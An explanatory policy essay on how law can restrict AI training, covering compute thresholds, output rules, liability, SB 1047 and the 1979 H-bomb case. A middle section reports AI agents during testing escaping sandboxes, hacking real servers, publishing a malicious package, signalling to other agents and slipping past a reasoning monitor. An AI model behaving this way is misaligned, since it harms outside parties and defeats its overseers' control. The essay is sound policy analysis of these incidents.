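# Restricting AI training by law: public data, private hardware, and rules on computation or outputs

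## The stages of making and using a model at which a law can apply

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) models by running enormous numbers of calculations on large collections of text, images and sound. Much of that material is on public websites, and the computers belong to companies, universities and individuals. Several governments now regulate parts of this work, and some proposals would forbid making or running certain models. Such proposals raise the question of whether a state may forbid people to run calculations on their own machines using data that anyone can read.

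The answer depends a good deal on which step the law applies to, and existing laws differ on this. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) separates an AI system into user inputs, the algorithms that process them, the model itself and the outputs. According to Paradis, Chinese rules prohibit outputs that endanger national security or promote terrorism. An American executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, instead required developers to report on models based on how much computation they had used to train them.

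Apertus, a Swiss language model, illustrates these stages. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, along with the data, the code and a long account of the work. This openness is unusual. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most of the advanced models.

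### Data and chips

The Apertus team began with 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from openly available sources in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The team removed pages from sites that had opted out through robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what automated visitors may not collect. They also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older copies of the web, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

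This stage involves writers, site owners, the archives that keep copies of the web, and the developer. Outsiders see little if the developer downloads an archive, as the Apertus team mostly did. Fetching pages directly from many sites is easier to notice. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that bulk fetching from the Swiss centre, some of it to check opt-outs, set off alarms at internet providers because the traffic resembled an attack meant to knock a site offline. A rule on data would forbid collecting or keeping certain material for training, or doing so against the owner's wishes.

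The next stage requires chips. Training used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 graphics processing units (GPUs) in a supercomputer named Alps. GPUs are chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia supplied them, HPE built the machine and the Swiss centre runs it; many developers rent such capacity instead. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main training run used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, equivalent to a steady draw of a little over two megawatts for 90 days.

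Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can easily find the largest projects because they need huge buildings and because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. This assumes that the best models will keep needing ever more computation in one place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the need for a single site is already loosening somewhat as developers learn to spread training across several. A rule on chips would forbid selling, owning or renting more than a set number without permission.

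### Training, and how to measure it

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights. Before training, they contain no useful information. During training, the computer takes a stretch of text, uses the current weights to predict each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across the whole collection of text until the predictions are good.

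Developers call this long first round pre-training. They then train the model on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers to questions, so that it follows instructions. Training an existing model further on narrower data is called fine-tuning, and someone other than the original developer can do it.

Laws that single out large training runs usually identify them by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they use. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware is. A slow machine can reach a large total if it runs for long enough, so a limit in FLOP applies to a training run, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine or a data centre.

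The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual shortcut for estimating the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the procedure just described. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, and it leaves out some calculation that depends on how much text the model handles at once. For Apertus it gives

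6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

against the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴.

An inspector who knows only the hardware can use another method, which the European Commission also accepts: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of that peak the chips actually reached. Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours on chips closely related to Nvidia's H100, for which the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Coles and colleagues report a throughput of 723 tokens per second per chip, which is about 31% of that peak and gives a total of 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the other figures. An inspector who instead assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its own worked examples, would get about 1.07 × 10²⁵. That is just over 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class, according to the European Commission's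 *General FAQ*. The inspector's error would also exceed the 30% that the Commission allows developers in such estimates.

At the same throughput, a single privately owned chip of this kind would need some 650 years to repeat the Apertus run, even if the whole model fitted in its memory. Institutions do pre-training at this scale, and it involves many people besides the developer. Coles and colleagues describe months of repairs to drivers, networks and storage, some done jointly with Nvidia and HPE. Suppliers and data-centre staff would therefore know that a large run was under way. An outsider might notice the power use, but could not tell from it what the chips were calculating.

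Belfield points out that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after putting it into use, so governments have used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capabilities. A rule at this stage would forbid starting or continuing a training run that fits a given description.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than the original training and is harder to notice. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says the Swiss developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 2 trillion further tokens, adding images and sound. By the formula, that is about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13% of the original run. The Stack reported that under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. An outside firm that had done the same work would therefore not have taken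 on those duties. Much smaller amounts of fine-tuning can matter too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model.

### Weights, running and release

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. The Apertus training data filled about 63 terabytes, but the finished 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 150 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the training data or the supercomputer. A stored copy is hard to detect from outside, so it can exist without anyone knowing except its holders and anyone who has stolen it. A law could forbid possession of certain weights or require their owner to guard them. The European Commission partly takes the second approach by treating the theft of weights as a serious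 incident, which developers of the most capable models must report.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The weights stay fixed and the computer only makes predictions, which takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token. For the large Apertus model, that is about 140 billion operations per token, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion weights, should need around 17 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer can provide.

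Who can observe inference depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a model for its customers receives every request. It can keep records and use filters to block some requests and answers. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, nobody else has to see the requests or answers. A rule on inference would forbid running a particular model, or would forbid offering it to others without such checks.

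Release determines which of those situations arises. With a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the file and lets people send requests to it over the internet. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, and anyone may download it, run it and fine-tune it. The Swiss team also published its data and code. Everyone can see that weights have been published, and developers cannot recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Developers can also lose control of the model's behaviour. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that further training can reverse any safeguards they put into Apertus, which is why they did some of their filtering on the training data. A rule on release would forbid publishing the weights, or forbid offering the model to the public in any form. Unless someone has already leaked or stolen the file, release is the last point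 at which one organisation controls every copy.

### Outputs and acts

An output is whatever the model produces in answer to a request, such as an essay, a picture or a piece of software. The user sees it, and so does the company running the model, if there is one. A rule on outputs would forbid generating certain content or passing it on. The developer may not be involved by then, because someone in another country could have downloaded the weights a year earlier and altered them.

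A law can also apply when a person acts on a model's output. Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's computers using software that a model wrote. The people concerned are now the intruder and the hospital, and the police have a harm to investigate. The law against breaking into computers applies whether the intruder wrote the software, bought it or got it from a model, and it doesn't restrict training or running the model.

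### Four kinds of rule, and liability

After choosing a stage, lawmakers must still decide how heavy the rule should be. The lightest kind of rule is a duty to report. When the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, the European Commission expected to be notified within two weeks by anyone who had trained, was training or was planning to train a model in the most capable class for the European market. A duty like this can apply before a model has produced any output, or even before it exists.

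A duty to test requires the developer to check a model for dangers or let someone else do so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses third-party assessment and legal protection for outside testers. A duty to test alone leaves the developer free to go ahead even if the results are bad.

Under a licence, the developer may not go ahead until an authority agrees. Belfield compares this to the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and describes how the rules could tighten over time. Developers would at first have to notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. Belfield also describes a separate approval before release. Under a ban, nobody can get permission. A licence can work almost like a ban if the authority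 may refuse on broad grounds or if no applicant can meet the conditions.

All four can work as advance rules, which apply before any harm has occurred. Under liability, a person has to pay or faces punishment after harm has occurred. A developer who trains a model without a required licence breaks an advance rule even if the model never hurts anyone, but would owe nothing under liability alone. Advance rules usually carry penalties too, but these differ from liability because they punish the breach of a duty, whether or not anyone is harmed. For example, the AI Act allows the Commission, from 2 August 2026, to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach their duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

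Some schemes fall between restrictions imposed in advance and liability for harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events after a model is in use. Harm would trigger a duty to report it, but nobody would have to pay damages. A law can also combine the two approaches by requiring a licence before training and imposing liability afterwards.

### What a proposed restriction has to settle

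Anyone drafting or judging a restriction on training or running models needs answers to the following questions.

1. Does it forbid a calculation, or something that the calculation produces?
2. Does it make a difference that anyone could lawfully read the training data?
3. How have states controlled other research that can serve both harmless and harmful ends, and does the comparison hold for AI?
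4. Who falls under the rule? The limit could be an amount of computation, a capability of the model or the size of the company.
5. Is the restriction compatible with constitutional protection of free speech?
6. How does it treat people who run models on their own machines, and does it conflict with a "right to compute", a legal right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes?
7. How would the authorities find out about a breach on private hardware, and how much would they have to inspect?
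8. Is the gain in safety large enough to justify the freedom that people lose?

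## Choosing between rules on computation and rules on outputs

A rule on computation applies to training or running a model, regardless of the outcome, while a rule on outputs applies to what the model generates or what people do with those outputs. A ban on large training runs would prevent harmless uses of the resulting models as well as harmful ones. A law against harmful outputs and acts would still allow the harmless uses, but nobody can break it until a model exists and has produced something. American lawmakers have argued since 2024 about which approach is better.

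### The case for acting on outputs and uses

*SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) is Jeremy Howard's letter about SB 1047, a Californian bill on large AI models, addressed to the bill's authors. Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the practice of pre-training a language model and then fine-tuning it, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. All of them are dual use, meaning they can serve harmless or harmful ends, and the maker cannot ensure that nobody does harm with them. If the law makes the maker liable for that harm anyway, Howard argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools. He would regulate the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous, as in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

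Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made the same point that year using the example of an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor manufacturers had to pay for every harmful use, Ng argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be of much use.

Governments regulate engines directly, most obviously for exhaust, because a dirty engine pollutes on every journey, whatever the driver is doing. Similarly, the choice between rules on computation and rules on outputs depends largely on whether the harm occurs regardless of how the AI system is used.

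Whether an AI model's output is harmful usually depends on how it is used, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may read like an ordinary work email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email never has access to it. To prevent this, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, such as the scanners that mail providers already run. Their essay is about deliberate misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

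Much of the law on harmful acts already exists. An executive order of June 2026 directed the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr. The statute that covers such break-ins, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is decades old.

Courts would still have to decide who is liable for which harms. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as produce text, to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The request was innocent, and the developer presumably knew nothing about the class. Lawyers disagree about whether developers should pay for any harm their agents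 cause (strict liability) or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented (negligence).

### The case for acting on computation

Rules on outputs depend on the authorities being able to intervene usefully once the harm is under way. This is doubtful for model weights, because nobody can recall every copy after a release or a theft. The police would have to enforce the law against everyone who holds a copy, including people in other countries.

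Timing is also a problem. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct than regulating computation, but considers it untenable to wait for them to appear, because by then the model could already do serious harm or be stolen. Estimates of what models can do go out of date quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. By July 2026, OpenAI's models were finding unknown flaws and combining them to enter another company's servers, and OpenAI expects open models to catch up soon.

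Some harms are also too large for compensation to help much. A developer could pay for a company's lost week of business, but it could not compensate people killed by an engineered pandemic, and it would run out of money long before it had paid the survivors. Bommasani and colleagues accept that powerful AI could do irreversible harm, but note that experts disagree about how likely this is.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) defended SB 1047 in *Fortune* as ordinary product safety regulation, like the rules governments already apply to cars, electrical appliances and buildings. But car regulation mostly begins when a manufacturer wants to sell, and nobody needs a licence to build a prototype in a closed workshop. To justify rules on training, supporters must also argue that a model can do damage before it is released, a claim that in 2024 was a prediction.

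### The breaches of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated computers that in many cases had no internet access. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. On 26 May, another agent got onto the internet by making that service send requests on its behalf. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand how much the activity mattered.

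In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those began looking for answers elsewhere. On 11 July, the agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

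Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then checked its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three breaches in July, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

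Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an outside application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 committed the fourth breach in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

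Axios reports that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Google was among the companies that disclosed unauthorised access or probing in September, according to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026).

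These breaches show that a model can harm outsiders before release, and in OpenAI's case the unauthorised behaviour began during training. All of them were far less serious than the catastrophes that supporters of SB 1047 had in mind.

They also give a rough test of whether safety is a property of the model. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls of its public product. The surroundings clearly mattered a great deal, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But in its September assessment, Anthropic put several models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts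 behaviour on the real internet, but context can't easily explain such a large difference between models in the same situation. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) fits this difference better, because it argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it.

Even the part that did depend on context does little to support the case for output rules. McDermid, Jia and Habli's *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally judge a system in its setting, such as the roads and weather where a self-driving car will operate. Here the setting was the developer's own test environment, with no customer or public use.

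### What an output rule would have caught

Different rules would have applied to these breaches at different points:

| Rule | Effect on the 2026 breaches |
|---|---|
| Ban on generating or distributing harmful content | Little. The hacking was part of a test, and no member of the public had asked for it. |
| Law against hacking | Applies after the break-in, if prosecutors can prove the required intent. |
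| Approval before release | None for research models that the developer never planned to release. |
| Duty to report large training runs | The government might have known that the models existed, but the agents would still have got out. |
| Duty to isolate and monitor models during training and testing | Applies before the break-in and addresses its cause. |

Requiring developers to test models before release might have made matters slightly worse, since most of the breaches happened during tests of dangerous capabilities. A legislature that requires such tests should also say how developers must contain them.

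The law against hacking, the CFAA, is the natural candidate for punishing harmful acts, but it fits awkwardly. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen and colleagues think a company could fall under it by switching off safeguards while leaving a capable model with a link to the outside. But recklessness is enough only for the damage; the access must be intentional, and OpenAI meant its models to stay in the sandbox.

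Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. The court upheld his conviction, but Morris had deliberately released the program onto a live network. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may also have a gap, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, because it may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a harmful system.

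Howard's own principle would not excuse the developers, because it protects the maker of a tool only from liability for what other people do with it, and here the developers used the tool themselves.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, and it wants a judge to make the company change those practices and give up the profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. An earlier civil suit, which OpenAI calls meritless, seeks an order to stop its agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). Florida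 has gone further and asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, Lau and colleagues report. If a court granted that order, a lawsuit over past harm would lead to something very like a licence for future training, with terms set by a judge instead of a legislature.

### When lawsuits are enough

In 1984 Steven Shavell, an economist and legal scholar, set out when a society should rely on lawsuits after harm and when it should set safety rules in advance. Both are meant to make people take as much care as their activity warrants. Shavell's article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four conditions that decide between them:

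1. whether the people creating the risk know more about it than the regulator does;
2. whether they could pay for all the harm they might cause;
3. whether they might escape a lawsuit;
4. how much each system costs to administer.

Liability works well when those who create a risk understand it best, because it lets them choose their own precautions. AI companies know far more than governments about their own models, which favours liability, but their advantage is smaller than in most industries. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. It also began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so a regulator that collected such reports from every company might learn of a danger before some of the developers did. The case for liability is clearer for a hobbyist who trains a small model at home, because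 the hobbyist knows what the model is for and a regulator could find out only at great expense.

*Ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit.* These two conditions work together. Suppose an accident would cause harm worth *h*, the person responsible has assets of *w*, and the victim has a probability *q* of suing successfully. The expected payment after an accident is *q* × min(*h*, *w*), where min means the smaller of the two amounts. The share of the harm that the responsible person expects to bear is therefore

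*q* × min(*h*, *w*) / *h*.

In an example with invented figures, a company with $50 billion and an even chance of facing a successful claim would expect to pay for half the harm from a $500 million accident, but only 0.5% of the harm from a $5 trillion catastrophe. A hobbyist with $100,000 and the same chance of facing a successful claim would also expect to pay for 0.5% of the harm after causing $10 million of damage. Liability therefore gives a rich company a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but a poor one to prevent the disasters that most worry supporters of training rules.

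The chance of a successful claim may be well below half, because victims cannot sue if they do not know that they have been harmed or who harmed them. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice an intrusion, but had to wait for OpenAI to explain where the attack had come from. Victims of a hobbyist's model would face the same problem, since the model may leave no records outside the hobbyist's own machine.

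*Administrative cost.* Courts spend money on liability only when somebody brings a claim, while a regulator must check everyone, even when nothing goes wrong. This difference hardly matters for frontier training, because Belfield counts only five to ten companies that a regulator would need to watch. But watching every hobbyist with a powerful graphics card would be very expensive and intrusive.

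Three of Shavell's conditions thus favour advance rules for frontier training, at least where the possible harm is very large, while the developers' better knowledge favours liability. For hobbyists, cost and knowledge favour leaving harm to the courts, but their limited ability to pay damages and the difficulty of tracing the harm favour advance rules. Those last two conditions matter little as long as small models cannot do much damage, so the argument for leaving hobbyists alone will weaken if small models become dangerous. Shavell thought a society could use both systems, and argued that following the regulations should not by itself excuse anyone from liability.

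### SB 1047 as a test of the argument

California came close to adopting a rule on computation in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the legislature passed it in August. The final bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, along with some large fine-tuned versions. Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety plan with tests. Before release or ordinary use, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or substantially help to cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks, and could not have proceeded if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would not have needed a licence, but the attorney general could have sued them.

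Opponents worried most about open models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill's original version would effectively outlaw new open models. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance objected that developers cannot shut down a model that other people have downloaded. The final bill addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Wiener said the bill would affect only a few companies and would not stifle open source. A critique in Tech Policy Press countered that training runs were growing so fast that the bill would soon cover harmless models, which developers could then not release openly.

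Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) raises a more basic objection, urging legislators to regulate systems, the finished products in which models operate, and not the models themselves. Howard later learned from a legislative committee that the bill's definition of AI had been meant for systems from the start. If so, the legislature confused models with systems in the text of the bill.

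Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

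The first two reasons imply opposite flaws in the bill. If small models are dangerous too, it should have covered more models, but if only high-risk uses matter, it was too broad. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested that same month, argue that policymakers should use modelling, simulation and the history of other technologies as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred.

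The events of 2026 count against the complaint about high-risk settings. The models that entered Hugging Face were not being used for sensitive work such as running a hospital or handling loan applications, so a law confined to such uses would have missed them. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Its ban on unreasonable risk exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The duties that applied before training might have helped, but only if the models were above the law's threshold. OpenAI says only that the main model was comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 1047 would also have required developers to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model acted without a user's request.

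The weaker law that Newsom signed in 2025 did not even do that. According to KQED, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation in which OpenAI's models escaped.

### Rules on release, internal use and the company

A rule on release is one of several options between forbidding a calculation and waiting for a harmful act. It leaves developers free to train what they like. Under Belfield's scheme for approval before release, a regulator that was not satisfied that a model was safe could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further fine-tuning. Requiring approval before release deals well with the problem that weights cannot be recalled once they are published, but it does nothing about theft before release or about models developers keep for themselves.

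A rule on internal use would fill that gap, and it could draw on the companies' own reforms. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly. It also requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

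Legislators should be wary of writing any one of these techniques into law. When Anthropic ran similar new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Requiring isolation looks safer, since Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

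Regulators would depend heavily on what companies told them about such incidents, and those accounts can change. In July Anthropic described its breaches as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that Claude had acted recklessly and that its reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated.

The third option is to regulate the company. Ball, the early critic of SB 1047, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed this in 2025 in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The law would apply to companies that do large-scale frontier development, identified by their spending on AI research, for example, rather than to particular models that cross a threshold. The companies would have duties covering their security, internal use of models and overall handling of risk. Banks and insurers already work under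 similar rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a trigger based on one training run fits AI development badly, because developers increasingly improve models after pre-training and by giving them more computation when they run.

This approach suits the 2026 breaches better than a rule about individual models. Companies failed in how they connected their test machines, read their logs and passed on warnings, and the failures involved several models, some unknown to the public. In September 2026 the White House took a similar approach in a voluntary accord. According to Lau and colleagues, six companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and external auditors.

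A rule on large companies would miss a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply. It also needs to cover work that those companies contract out. Anthropic's breaches all happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular, which might well be too small for the law to cover. The developer would have to remain responsible for containing the model wherever it was running.

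## Deciding whether it matters that the training data are public

Some opponents of rules on training argue that if people may read public web pages, remember them and draw conclusions from them, the state should also let them have a computer do much the same. This objection does not depend on how dangerous the models are.

### From reading to training

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

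1. Anyone may lawfully read each item in a collection.
2. Anyone who may read each item may also read all of them and learn from them together.
3. Training a model is a way of learning from the items, and using a machine to do it makes no legal difference.
4. Anyone may therefore lawfully train a model on the collection.

The first premise holds for most of the open web, though not for pirated books or leaked files. There are good reasons to accept the second. Historians and journalists make their living by putting together facts that anyone could have found, and a law limiting how many public facts someone may know would be hard to reconcile with a free society.

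But a collection can reveal things that its parts do not. In 1989 the US Supreme Court let the FBI refuse a journalist's request for a summary of one man's criminal record. Courts and police stations across the country held the underlying records, many of them open to the public. The Court found that a single summary threatened the man's privacy in a way that the scattered files did not, because few people would have looked for them all. The case was about what the government must disclose, not what a private person may compile, but the reasoning about privacy applies to both.

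The third premise is weaker. Someone who has read a whole library forgets most of it and can teach the rest to only a few people at a time, whereas any number of people can copy a trained model and use it at the same time.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only learning from the data. A chemist may learn how explosives work from library books and still need a licence to manufacture them. Similarly, a state could accept that anyone may train on public data and still restrict releasing or running the resulting model.

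### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known attempt to suppress information assembled from public sources came in 1979. The Progressive, a left-wing American monthly, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he read unclassified material, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them why. He worked out from this how a hydrogen bomb operates.

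In late February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the department to check the facts. Officials replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers weapon designs even when a private citizen works them out. They offered to help rewrite those parts, but the editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

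The government argued that it could censor information from the public domain if it threatened immediate and irreparable harm when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge sided with the government on several grounds. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, had sworn that the public literature did not reveal the design in the article. Warren agreed that some of its vital concepts were not public. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and ask the right questions. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

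Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that fail, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the United States first exploded one, which suggested to him that the secret was not easy to find.

His final ground was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court or legislature could put that right, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might help to cause a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

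The magazine soon had new evidence, two government reports that a researcher had found on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had put them there after declassifying them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Warren still kept the injunction in place in June. He held that an official error did not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He also found that newspaper and magazine articles had hinted at the concepts too vaguely to count. By his account, two of the three concepts might already have been public in March, but the third was not.

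The case ended because of Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had worked out his own design without seeing Morland's and described it in a letter to a senator, which the Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed on 16 September. The government then abandoned its case, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia. In that issue, The Progressive told its readers that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. Scientists at another government laboratory had likewise complained in April that the government's own sworn statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely right.

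The case is weaker support for suppressing public information than it first appears. A single trial judge decided it on written statements, without a full trial, and no appeals court ruled on his decision. He found that at least one vital concept was not public, so he did not have to decide whether the government could suppress a collection made entirely of public facts. He also restrained only publication. Nobody sued Morland for reading, asking questions or thinking, the activities that proponents of the public-data argument compare to training. The nearest parallel to publication in AI is releasing a model's weights, or perhaps offering its answers to the public.

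Warren's remarks about skill are more useful to supporters of restrictions. He thought scattered facts were fairly safe because few people could pick out the right ones and fit them together. A capable model can do that for people who lack the skill, so scattered facts may not stay safe.

How much this matters depends on what else an attacker needs. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that scientists had freely published the basic physics of the atomic bomb before the war, but that making the weapon required infrastructure. Factories and materials remained an obstacle after Morland's article, and experts dispute whether any other country has since built a hydrogen bomb. Breaking into a company's computers requires no factory, while spreading a disease would require materials and laboratory skill, but far less than a weapons programme does.

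### Faces, personal data and books

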